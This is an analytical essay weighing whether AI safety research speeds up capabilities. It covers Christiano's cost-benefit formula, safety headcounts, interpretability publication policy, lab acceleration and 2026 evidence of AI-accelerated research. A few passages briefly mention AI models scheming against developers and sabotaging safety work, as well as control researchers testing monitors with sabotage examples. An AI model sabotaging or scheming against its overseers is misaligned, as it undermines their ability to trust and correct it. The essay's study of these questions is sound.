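The reply's last main objection is that skill may not be the bottleneck. Models still flatter users and break their developers' rules, so people might not trust one with alignment research even if it were good at it. The author expects the skills to come with more capable models anyway, and prefers to work on trustworthiness directly. This objection has some force, because Redwood Research's essay mostly sets aside the danger of AIs that scheme against their developers, on the assumption that somebody handles it separately. But if the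 skills arrive only with more capable models, those models will also be harder to trust, which is why Greenblatt and Stastny wanted the skills early.

How a company uses the improvement matters as much as the improvement itself. Another LessWrong post, broadly sympathetic to Redwood Research's argument, points out that a careful company could hand research over to a weaker, safer model and keep more of its lead over competitors. A company that trains its models until a fixed date regardless would only get a model that is better at strategy, and possibly at scheming. If the company never hands over the research, human checking will remain the bottleneck and the improvement will achieve little. The case for deliberate acceleration is therefore fairly weak unless the leading developer is willing to stop at a lower level of capability.

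### Which research AI will automate first

How much time is left for safety work depends on whether AI speeds up safety research or capabilities research first. A forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the order in which AI would make progress ten times as fast in five areas of each. The forecaster scored every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning easier automation, then averaged these scores with those from three chatbots, giving the chatbots' scores less weight.

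The weighted average was 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. The table gives the average score for each factor.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour matters more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More routine engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
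| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

Agent scaffolding, the software that turns a language model into an agent, scored highest at 7.35, followed by making the training and use of models more efficient at 7.09. Alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04. But some safety research scored higher than some capabilities research. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI that nobody can fully trust, scored 5.78. Research on the main training run scored 5.37 because it needs so much compute.

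The forecaster spent about a week on this and warned that the result is sensitive to the weights. Capabilities research stays ahead if the risk of sabotage is left out. Capabilities research would fall behind if the weight on labour mattering more than compute rose from 2.5 to about 5.5. That higher weight could be reasonable if AI makes research labour very cheap while chips remain scarce. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect additional labour, relative to additional compute, to help safety work more than capabilities work.

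A commenter disputed the nearly equal scores for task length. Once AI can do week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better may also take a long time, which will slow much of capabilities research. Many alignment experiments can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter made exceptions for efficiency research, which holds capability constant, and for the main training run, where researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. The forecaster also agreed with another commenter that safety research can often use large amounts of mediocre work. For instance, control researchers need many examples of sabotage to test their monitoring, and even amateurish ones help.

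A difference of 1.24 points can't be converted into months. The scores also leave out how far people can divide the work, which Soares's argument depends on. The low score for alignment theory partly reflects a judgement about AI's creativity that may already be out of date.

The forecast is more useful for finding what holds safety research back. Most of its gap with capabilities research comes from less clear feedback. If safety researchers could measure their progress as clearly as capabilities researchers do, the average for safety would rise to 6.39, almost level with capabilities. The forecaster recommends building better tests, including models with deliberate flaws for researchers to find and fix. Such tests could make automated safety research possible sooner without first making AI better at conceptual reasoning, so safety work should lose less time than if AI gained the skills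 that Greenblatt and Stastny want to improve.

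## The whole calculation, for the field and for one project

Christiano estimated every part of the calculation numerically in the comments on Conjecture's 2023 essay. He concluded that the harm from capabilities externalities is roughly 1–10% of the value of safety research. He would still prefer the topic that speeds up AI less if two were otherwise equal, but he didn't think acceleration should be a major reason for choosing one safety project over another.

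### Christiano's estimate

Christiano multiplied three numbers. A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which he put at 1% or 10% depending on how broadly safety work is defined. B is how much these safety researchers speed up capabilities by doing safety research without worrying about side effects, divided by how much they would speed them up by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10% for B. C is the exchange rate, and he used 10 because that makes safety research about a tenth of the world's useful preparation.

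Suppose A is 10%, and follow the safety field through one month. It produces one month of safety progress, by definition. All AI researchers together produce a month of capabilities progress, so a tenth of them would produce a tenth of a month, or three days, if they worked on capabilities. Because they work on safety instead, they speed up capabilities by only a tenth of that, which is about seven hours. At an exchange rate of 10, seven lost hours cancel three days of safety progress. The field has gained a month and lost three days, so the cost is 10% of the benefit. In general,

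**cost ÷ benefit = A × B × C**

which gives 10% × 10% × 10 = 10%, or 1% if A is 1%.

In his defence of RLHF, Christiano gave three reasons to expect a small result. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the field (A), they aren't trying to speed anything up (B), and extra people working on the same problem add less and less. The formula leaves out the third reason. It assumes linear effects, so a tenth of the researchers would produce a tenth of the progress. With the crowding exponent of 0.3 used earlier, 10% more people add only 3% more progress, and the lost time falls from 10% of the benefit to 3%.

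That reduction applies to the safety field as a whole. Safety research gets crowded too, so one additional safety researcher adds less progress than the average colleague. If crowding is equally bad in both fields, the two effects cancel and the original 10% still applies.

The formula also assumes that safety researchers would have average productivity if they switched to capabilities. Hobbhahn and Räuker suspected that such researchers might do more than their share to accelerate AI, because they are unusually interested in AGI, while most of the field works on other things. The formula also assumes that safety researchers would otherwise not have worked on AI, but someone who leaves capabilities research for safety slows capabilities down as long as B is below 1.

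### How many safety researchers there are

The latest headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 and 100. The technical figure adds up estimated staff numbers at 67 active organisations, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published research and some intuition.

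The count is probably too low. It lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but one commenter believed the true number was above 40. It also leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety. Another commenter noticed that the figures for past years had risen with each revision, and estimated from this that the current total might need to rise by 50–100%, to between 900 and 1,200.

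Nobody has made a comparable count of all AI researchers. With 600 safety researchers, Christiano's range for A corresponds to a total of between 6,000 and 60,000. If about 10,000 people do frontier AI research, A is 6%, or 12% with the larger count of safety researchers. Counting papers instead gives a little over 1%. Hobbhahn and Räuker found 533 papers from 2021 that matched a set of safety keywords, and between 35,000 and 47,000 on machine learning or AI in general. Much of that general research has little to do with AGI, so the frontier headcount is the better guide.

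A may be falling. The technical safety field grew by about 21% a year, while a commenter estimated that capabilities research grows by 30–40%. If both rates continue, A will shrink by 7–14% of its value each year. The new data therefore don't change Christiano's range, but the true value is probably in its upper half if only frontier research counts.

### Two corrections

Christiano thought most of the things he had left out would lower the estimate. The largest is that the formula counts safety research as only a tenth of what makes the world safer, but treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings dangerous AI closer. Better chips, experience with products and the training of new engineers also bring it closer. Christiano attributed less than 30% of the progress toward dangerous AI to capabilities research, which lowers the estimate from 1–10% to 0.3–3%. His personal estimate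 was about 1%.

The 30% is a guess. In the earlier calculation, where efficiency grew tenfold a year and compute fivefold, efficiency accounted for nearly 60% of progress. That calculation did not include products and training, but if 60% is right, the loss is 0.6–6%.

The other correction is for what safety research would lose by avoiding externalities. Suppose safety researchers give up 30% of possible topics because results there might help capabilities. Christiano guessed that this would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling everything down by 30%. The guess makes more sense as a comparison with having 30% fewer researchers than with losing 30% of output, because four times that loss would be more than the field produces.

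Giving up topics is worse than losing the same share of people from every topic, because it crowds the topics that remain. Suppose each topic's output rises with the number of people working on it to the power 0.3. If every topic loses 30% of its people, the field's output falls by only 10%, because the people who remain get in one another's way less. If everyone instead leaves 30% of the topics and moves to the rest, output falls by 22%, a little over twice as much. With an exponent of 0.2, the losses are 7% and 25%, a ratio of 3.6.

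On these figures, avoiding the topics is worthwhile only if their externalities offset more than a fifth of everything the safety field achieves. Christiano estimates that the externalities of all topics together offset about 1%.

### The critics' inputs

Christiano considered B the most substantial point of disagreement. He had the impression that many people in the safety community would put it at around 1, or around 10 for the alignment work they considered good. The table shows the harm from externalities as a percentage of the benefit of safety work, with C set to 10. The middle column uses 600 safety researchers out of 10,000.

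| B | A = 1% | A = 6% | A = 10% | A = 6%, with capabilities research as 30% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 100% | 18% |
| 10 | 100% | 600% | 1,000% | 180% |

Christiano agreed that externalities would be worth thinking about if B were 1, and would be a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 10. But a B of 10 is hard to believe if A is 10%, because safety researchers would then be accidentally advancing capabilities as much as all AI researchers together. It is easier to believe for a small group, such as 1% of researchers who account for a tenth of capabilities progress.

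Christiano's career is evidence that such people exist. He thought he had shortened the timeline by a few days, which is about thirty times what an average researcher in a field of 10,000 would account for in three years of direct capabilities work, without allowing for crowding. Part of his work was close to capabilities research, and the field was smaller then, so thirty is too high an estimate of B. Still, if 30 people in a safety field of 1,000 had a B of 30 and everyone else had a B of 0.1, the average would be about 1, so a typical researcher's B is a poor guide to the field's.

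A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) made a more theoretical argument for a high B, which is that understanding a network, aligning it and improving it are all part of one technology tree. Quantum mechanics doesn't divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs, and in the commenter's view the theory of neural networks won't divide neatly either. The commenter wanted tools that would let people work out how the Go program AlphaGo chooses its moves and then write an equivalent program by hand. Anyone who could do that would probably also see how to build a better AlphaGo. People found today's network designs largely by trial and error, so there may be a lot to improve.

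If this is right, interpretability research has had a low B so far only because it hasn't worked very well. Hobbhahn and Chan accept much of this. They knew of only two capabilities papers that interpretability research had motivated, and they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that also made it more capable. But they expect the benefits for safety and capabilities to grow together.

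The argument shows that successful safety research would have large side effects, but not that the ratio of side effects to safety would be high. If better tools multiply both by ten, A × B × C doesn't change. The ratio gets worse only if capabilities researchers can use the new understanding sooner or more easily than safety researchers can. That is possible, since there are many more capabilities researchers, and one participant thought improving networks was empirically easier than understanding them.

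Where people work may also matter. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that inspecting and aligning models inside an AI company helps the company turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building those capabilities. In the interpretability discussion, one participant suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce work that excited the people around it, who were most excited by better models. Another expected the team to have almost complete freedom to choose its research, but neither offered direct evidence.

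Two participants also disagreed about how much engineers learn from interpretability. One noted that machine learning courses often assign articles by Chris Olah, who leads that team, and offered to bet at two to one that at least one of his articles would be among the ten readings good engineers recommend most. The other expected the list to consist of advice on debugging and software libraries, and thought people who aren't trying to improve performance rarely improve it, because it is difficult and many others are already trying.

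### Whether the safety work helps

Christiano suspected that many critics call a project harmful on balance because they don't believe it makes AI any safer. If it doesn't, the project isn't worth doing even if it has no side effects, and Christiano thought that arguing about side effects obscures the main point.

The two objections are easy to confuse because they have similar effects in the formula. A C of 10 means that nine parts of the world's preparation come from elsewhere and one part from safety research. Someone who thinks safety research is only a tenth as useful as that would count it as a tenth of a part, which raises C to 91. With A and B both at 10%, the cost then rises from 10% of the benefit to 91%. This critic reaches almost the same conclusion as someone who puts B at 100%, but agrees with Christiano about every effect on capabilities.

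The critic and the researcher have to discuss whether the method would work on a dangerous system, because more evidence about timelines won't settle that disagreement. Christiano addressed this question when he conceded that RLHF would lose most of its justification if the whole approach behind it was impractical.

### A project with ten people

An average team of ten in a safety field of 1,000 does 1% of the field's work, so in a year it produces 3.65 days of safety progress. Dividing by a C of 10 gives a break-even shortening of 0.365 days, or nearly nine hours. If the team's work brings dangerous AI forward by more than that, it does more harm than good.

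If there are 10,000 AI researchers, ten average ones working directly on capabilities account for nearly nine hours of a year's progress. With B at 0.1, the safety team accounts for 53 minutes. If capabilities research drives 30% of progress, that falls to 16 minutes. The average team is therefore well below its break-even point, which it would reach only if it spent the whole year on capabilities and still produced its usual safety results.

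A single discovery can exceed the team's break-even many times over. With efficiency growing tenfold a year and compute fivefold, a lasting efficiency gain of 0.4% across the whole field shortens the timeline by about nine hours. The 5% training trick described earlier, published six months before anyone else would have found it, shortened it by more than five days on generous assumptions, about fifteen times the team's break-even.

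So a team can often skip the detailed estimate. If it has found nothing that would help people train better models in general, the lost time is probably well below nine hours. Otherwise, it needs to work out how much the finding helps, how many developers would use it and how soon they would have found it themselves.

An unusually productive team can justify more shortening. If it achieves ten times as much for safety as an average team of its size, it produces 36.5 days of safety progress in a year and breaks even at 3.65 days of shortening. To justify the 5% trick, it would have to be about fifteen times as productive as average, with ten people doing 15% of the work of a field of 1,000. Some research teams may well be that productive, but most teams that believe they are will be wrong.

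Higher productivity doesn't improve the ratio of safety progress to capability acceleration if both grow equally. A team that is ten times as good at understanding networks might produce ten times as much of each. Its project would then have the same ratio as an average team's, but ten times the net benefit or harm.

The break-even also depends on whether the ten people are additional. With a crowding exponent of 0.3, adding ten people to 990 others raises the field's output by 0.3% instead of 1%, and the break-even shortening drops to 2.6 hours. The expected acceleration also falls if crowding among capabilities researchers is just as bad. But crowding doesn't reduce a measured efficiency gain, so a team that has found one should use the lower break-even.

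Judging teams one at a time can make the field look worse than it is. Suppose that 99 of a hundred average teams each shorten the timeline by 53 minutes, and the other makes a discovery that shortens it by ten days. That team does far more harm than its safety work makes up for. But the average shortening is still only about 3.3 hours per team, well under nine hours, so funding all hundred was a good decision.

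### Publishing interpretability research

A team with a finished result only has to weigh the additional safety from letting more people see it against the additional acceleration. Hobbhahn and Chan discuss this choice for mechanistic interpretability and find no general answer, because the balance depends on the particular result.

Publication lets other safety researchers build on the work and criticise it. It also attracts newcomers and makes the field more respectable to academics. But most people who read a machine learning paper care more about capabilities than alignment. They might use an insight directly, let it inspire a new design, or use interpretability tools to check more quickly whether a change to a model has worked.

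Hobbhahn and Chan stress that a few findings account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. If a team publishes five minor results and nothing goes wrong, it has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of a breakthrough on superposition, the way networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons. It might let people read what a language model is computing, but it might also cut the cost of running transformers by a factor of ten.

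They don't express this in units of time, but the method allows it. If the breakthrough also made training ten times cheaper, the field would need about seven months to make the same gain at the growth rates used above. With C at 10, the breakthrough would have to be worth almost six years of the whole safety field's work.

Most results don't cause a jump this large, so the probability matters. If publishing the ten-person team's work adds all of its 3.65 days of safety progress, publication breaks even at about a one in 600 chance of causing the seven-month jump. If the team could get four-fifths of that benefit by sending the result privately to a few trusted groups, publication would add only the remaining fifth, and the break-even chance would fall to about one in 3,000. Both figures assume that the private version doesn't leak and that nobody else would have made the discovery soon.

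This supports differential publishing, the policy Hobbhahn and Chan recommend. They think most of the direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small group of researchers working on similar problems. A team with a risky result can start with a private document for people it trusts, then post it on a forum that alignment researchers read, then release a paper, and finally submit it to a major conference. Starting small matters because the team can't narrow the audience later. New insights into how networks work in general deserve the most care, methods for detecting what a network represents deserve less, and another example of a known kind of circuit deserves hardly any.

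Several researchers gave Hobbhahn and Chan their opinions. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, wanted a large, open field, and thought that if a result would be harmful to publish, the team should usually have chosen a different project. Stephen Casper noted that most methods for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish those methods freely. Soares would have liked a large community that shares everything internally and nothing outside, but said this would take "magic coordination powers".

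Secrecy also slows the research itself. In the comments, someone quoted the writer 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools to software libraries, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. 1a3orn would prefer a world in which everyone can look inside their models, even if capabilities are six months further ahead after five years. At a C of 10, those six months equal a loss of five years of the safety field's work at its current pace. Widely used tools might be worth that loss if they reveal deception in real models, but not if developers mainly use them to make their models better.

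Another participant, who teaches at the University of Melbourne, argued that academics will publish something anyway, so it is better to draw them into interpretability than to leave them writing capabilities papers. In a field of 10,000, an average researcher who switches from capabilities to safety work with a B of 0.1 adds about 47 minutes to the timeline each year. Publication could therefore lengthen the timeline if the published research is what persuades these academics to switch.

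### Accelerating AI on purpose

The acceleration discussed so far has been a by-product. Christiano thought a much bigger issue was people deliberately advancing AI to make it safer, either by giving safety-conscious developers more influence or by making AI arrive more gradually. He also thought these decisions were closer to the line between doing good and harm.

With A and B both at 10%, the side effects of the entire safety field take about 3.65 days off the timeline each year. Christiano estimated that the launch of ChatGPT alone took off one to four weeks, or about two to eight years' worth of those side effects. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks equals about 15 to 31 years' worth. People who set out to advance AI choose the work that advances it most, so neither a B of 10% nor the assumption of average productivity applies to them.

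Conjecture agreed that this was the main problem. It had an internal policy for handling dangerous findings, and had written the essay about people who push the frontier because more advanced systems might be more useful to study. It wanted them to meet a very high standard of evidence. Capabilities work brings money and prestige, which makes arguments for it easy to believe. Any group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so if ten groups estimate the effect of the same step and nine conclude that it is harmful, the tenth can still take it.

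Shah replied that the alignment researchers he knew felt the opposite pressure, because they gained status in their community by working on safety and were uncomfortable contributing to a danger that could end humanity. This is a fair answer for individual researchers, but it is less convincing for companies, which need investors and customers to pay for the next model.

In 2023, Christiano thought OpenAI was probably making existential safety worse, despite its altruistic reasons for accelerating AI, though he didn't consider the case obvious. He thought Anthropic also brought powerful AI closer, but by significantly less, and that it had a more credible claim to be safer than its competitors, so its expected effect seemed good to him. He was still uneasy about its plan and said he wouldn't pursue it himself.

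Conjecture asked how Christiano could hold both views. A newcomer to the field couldn't follow the reasoning from outside, and could see only another company building systems like ChatGPT and doing some safety research. Christiano had given no figures for either company, so nobody could check the comparison. He later became a trustee of Anthropic.

Critics point out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. One critic guessed in 2025 that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. On this view, an assessment of Anthropic that starts at its founding leaves out the largest acceleration its founders caused. That omission matters for judging the founders, but less for judging what the company does now, because closing Anthropic wouldn't undo GPT-3.

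In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic and reached a verdict close to Christiano's. He tentatively thought the company does more good than harm in expectation, even though it intensifies the race and shortens timelines. A leading AI company can set an example in testing for danger, publish credible evidence of risks and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he was less sure than he would have liked.

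Carlsmith doesn't estimate days either, but the formula shows which benefits his case has to depend on. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, out of about 600 in the whole field. If they are average, they produce 0.8 months of safety progress a year. Suppose the company has shortened the timeline by one month. At a C of 10, its safety researchers would need more than 12 years to make up for the lost month, or about 6 if the count misses half of them. Unless they are far more productive than average or the company's acceleration is very small, their research can't justify the company by itself. Most of the benefit has to come from Anthropic's influence on other developers and on governments, as Carlsmith argues, or from its taking the place of a more reckless competitor.

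Carlsmith didn't think his verdict on Anthropic settled whether to work there. He knew people concerned about safety whose work seemed good to him even though their institutions were much more likely to be harmful. A researcher who joins a company adds their own safety progress and acceleration, but isn't responsible for what the company would have done without them. For someone working on safety, the additional acceleration may be only a few minutes a year. It would be much larger if their presence helped the company recruit, raise money or win trust it didn't deserve. Carlsmith wrote his post partly to show how limited his endorsement of Anthropic was.

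## How far the answer moves when the inputs change

Christiano estimated that the harm from capabilities externalities is about 1% of the benefit of safety research. He multiplied several guesses to get this figure, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Multiplying three guesses

Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, have central values that multiply to 1%, and someone is 90% sure that each input lies between a tenth of its central value and ten times that value. Suppose also that each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high.

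Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. A bell curve has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so the natural logarithm of each input has a standard deviation of ln 10 ÷ 1.645, or 1.40. If the three errors are independent, their variances add, and the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 1.40 × √3, or 2.42. The 90% range of the product is

**1% × e^(±1.645 × 2.42)**

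which is a factor of 54 in either direction, or from about 0.02% to 54%. Multiplying the three upper limits would give 1,000%, but there is only a one in 8,000 chance that all three inputs exceed their upper limits at once.

The mean loss is 19% of the benefit, much higher than the median of 1%. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and here that factor is 19. The mean is higher because large values raise it more than small values lower it. For example, if a loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, both are a factor of ten away from 1%, but their average is about 5%.

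Expected value depends on the mean because a rare loss counts in proportion to its size. On these assumptions, externalities outweigh the benefit in only 3% of cases, but those cases account for 70% of the average harm. Reasoning from the 1% alone therefore leaves out most of the expected harm.

Safety research still comes out well ahead, with a mean cost equal to 19% of the benefit. But about a third of that mean comes from cases in which the cost is more than ten times the benefit, which have a one in 450 chance under the lognormal curve. With C at 10, such a case would require safety researchers to accidentally advance capabilities more than the whole AI field does on purpose. Leaving these cases out lowers the mean to about 13%.

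| Uncertainty in each input | Correlation between inputs | 90% range of the cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0 | 0.15% to 7% | 2% |
| Factor of 10 | −0.2 | 0.05% to 22% | 6% |
| Factor of 10 | 0 | 0.02% to 54% | 19% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.3 | 0.006% to 155% | 110% |
| Factor of 10 | 0.5 | 0.004% to 280% | 360% |

The central estimate is 1% in every row. A fairly modest correlation between the errors is enough to raise the average loss above the benefit, because the inputs are then more likely to be too low at the same time.

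Some errors could plausibly push several inputs in the same direction. If very few people do research that matters for AGI, safety researchers make up a larger share of them (a higher A), and their work is probably also closer to what AGI needs (a higher B). Someone who wants a project to go ahead may favour low values for every input. Other errors offset one another. Counting only frontier researchers raises A, but B should fall because safety research is then compared with a higher standard of direct capabilities work.

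Averaging C across scenarios can also mislead, because the value of safety research is in its denominator. If that research is nearly worthless, C becomes very large even though the harm in days is no larger. Suppose a month of safety progress is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 0.01, and the externalities do 0.1 units of harm either way. The harm is 10% of the benefit in the first case and 1,000% in the second, for an average of 505%. But the average harm is 0.1 units and the average benefit is about 0.5, so the work is clearly worth doing. A funder should average the harm and the benefit separately, then compare them.

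### When progress speeds up

If efficiency doubles every six months, a 5% efficiency gain equals 13 days of progress. If progress ran seven times faster, a safety team's training trick that produced the same gain would shorten the timeline by less than two days. The amount of safety work lost would depend on how much safety research also sped up. If it ran seven times faster too, the loss would still equal 13 days of work at the old pace, and the harm would be unchanged. If it ran only twice as fast, the loss would equal a little under four days of work at the old pace.

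Legislators don't work faster when AI does. They would lose under two days instead of 13, but they would also have fewer days left. If, as guessed earlier, each doubling of the remaining period is worth a fixed share of the future, then making the period one-seventh as long makes each day worth seven times as much, so the total loss is the same.

The factor of seven comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text before developers train it for particular tasks. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next. A lower value means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

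*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses results from OpenAI's tests of 13 models on held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. A fit with two straight lines shows loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that efficiency now doubles seven times as fast. That would shorten a six-month doubling time to 26 days, or growth of about 16,000-fold a year. Loss also falls when a developer uses more computing power, and OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and compute investments.

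The conversion also depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach, which nobody knows. Suppose each doubling of effective compute removes the same fraction of the gap between the current loss and that floor. If the floor is 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 closes a quarter of the gap. If the floor is 0.7, the same fall closes half of it and takes 2.4 times as many doublings. A small improvement in loss near the floor can therefore represent many doublings of effective compute.

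The earlier slope is also a poor baseline. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved enormously through later stages of training. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden fall may be a one-off, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power that was already available. Averaging the two slopes over four years, with the last nine months at the steeper one, gives about 0.047 a year, which is roughly twice the earlier slope and much closer to what other measures suggest.

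The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that an index Anthropic compiles from benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. If equal steps on the index represent equal multiples of efficiency, a gain that used to be worth 13 days is now worth about 7, or between 5 and 9 across that range.

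METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of it. Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. With the exponent of 0.3 on labour used earlier, a twelvefold increase in labour would make progress 2.1 times as fast, which is close to the measured figure. The match is loose, since people often overestimate such gains and the stronger models arrived only during the period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but found it hard to say by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid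 Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

OpenAI attributed a smaller share of its falling loss to automation, though it had seen AI contribute meaningfully to the design of its latest models. The two companies were explaining different measurements, so these accounts don't conflict. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's series of short posts, offers another explanation for Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models may have had the same acceleration a year later, in which case AI doing research need not have contributed much to it.

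Results also vary with the task. Epoch AI examined four metrics and found no acceleration on the one that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on real internal work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. A doubling of the pace is a reasonable central guess for the leading companies, but a sevenfold increase is not.

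The old doubling times are therefore the first inputs to replace. Headcounts are also out of date, because they leave out the research labour that AI now supplies. If AI supplies half of all research labour and the number of people rises by 10%, total labour rises by 5% and the pace by about 1.5%, half the earlier estimate. If each newcomer also brings a team of AI agents, total labour rises by 10% and the earlier estimate holds. For the same reason, A should now be safety's share of all research labour, including AI's.

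If AI helps rivals search, estimates of how long others would have taken to find a result should be shorter too. That reduces both the harm from publishing a trick early and the credit for publishing a safety result early. Christiano's C dates from 2023 and probably needs the largest revision, because he expected a lost day to matter more as AI approached dangerous levels.

### Rare discoveries and races

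Based on the earlier headcount estimate, the average safety team of ten shortens the timeline by about 53 minutes a year. If this is a true average over all teams, it already includes the occasional team that makes a major discovery. People often use such an average to estimate the effect of a typical team, which is a different quantity.

Suppose 53 minutes is the median instead, with a lognormal spread. If the 90% range runs from a tenth of that to ten times as much, the mean is 2.4 hours, well below the team's break-even of nearly nine hours. If the range runs from a hundredth to a hundred times as much, the mean is about 45 hours, and teams on average do five times as much harm as good. Moving from the narrower range to the wider one raises the chance of a discovery that takes seven months off the timeline from about one in three billion to one in a thousand. We can't tell from records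 of ordinary projects which range is closer to the truth, because a thousand ordinary results are compatible with both.

A team can name the large discoveries its work might lead to, such as the breakthrough on superposition that Hobbhahn and Chan described, and estimate the chance and size of each one separately. This works better than widening the range until it feels safe, which doesn't solve the problem. A discovery's size may also change with scale, as the transformer's advantage did. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a network design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one with 100,000 times the compute. With a six-month doubling time, the design is worth 25 days at the small scale and a year at the large one.

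Races are also hard to estimate because the effect of a release depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a release directly shortens the timeline by one day, and has a 5% chance of starting a race that makes the whole field 10% faster for the remaining five years. The race would shorten the timeline by about 166 days, so it adds about eight days to the expected shortening. In 19 cases out of 20 no race would start, and a team that had estimated one day would conclude that its estimate had been right.

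The answer also depends heavily on which company changes pace and how large the lead is. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 had probably used up much of the company's lead of several months. If the leader waits four months, the frontier stands still for all four months if its lead is five months, but for only two weeks if its lead is two weeks, because a rival then moves it. A company that is three months behind can speed up by six weeks without bringing dangerous AI any closer, unless the leader responds by speeding up too.

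Other companies' responses can work in both directions. Amodei hopes that responsible practices at Anthropic will push other companies to adopt them. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set the same example from second place. There is no unit yet for measuring either effect, and a formula that counts only the company's own research leaves both out.

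### The technology tree

Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes a game in which whether a discovery helps or harms depends on the rest of the field, whereas so far we have always counted a shorter timeline as a harm. Players unlock technologies in a tree, and each one comes faster when its prerequisites are in place. Some technologies at the far end are forms of superintelligent AI, with the beneficial ones marked yellow and the dangerous ones red. As soon as anyone unlocks either kind, the hastiest researchers start building it, so humanity needs to unlock a yellow one before a red one.

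Some of the other players unlock whatever interests them, some look for profit, and some head for the nearest superintelligence regardless of colour. Steiner calls a technology good if receiving it for free would improve the chance of reaching yellow first, given what is already known and how everyone else will behave. The same technology can therefore be good in one year and bad in another.

Suppose a team invents a tool for understanding networks that the field would otherwise get in three years. A safe design and a dangerous design both need the tool, but the safe one also needs a reliable way to specify goals, and the dangerous one also needs a cheaper way to train. Other people will discover one of those two methods in a year and the other in two years. If the team keeps the tool to itself, both designs become possible in year three, and each is equally likely to be built first.

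| What arrives in year one | First superintelligence if the team publishes now | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A way to specify goals | Safe design, in year one | 50% rises to 100% |
| Cheaper training | Dangerous design, in year one | 50% falls to 0% |

Publishing brings the first superintelligence forward by two years in both rows, but it secures a good outcome in one row and rules one out in the other. It helps on balance only if goal specification has a more than 50% chance of arriving first. A better estimate of the two years wouldn't help the team decide, because the decision depends on which of two discoveries other people make first.

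Steiner also doubts that safety researchers can assume they have little effect on capabilities because so many other people work on AI. Perhaps 300,000 people were working on AI and 300 on alignment. But a major machine learning conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness, most of them about present-day products. Steiner guesses that there are effectively about ten competitors doing the kind of robustness research that would matter for superintelligence.

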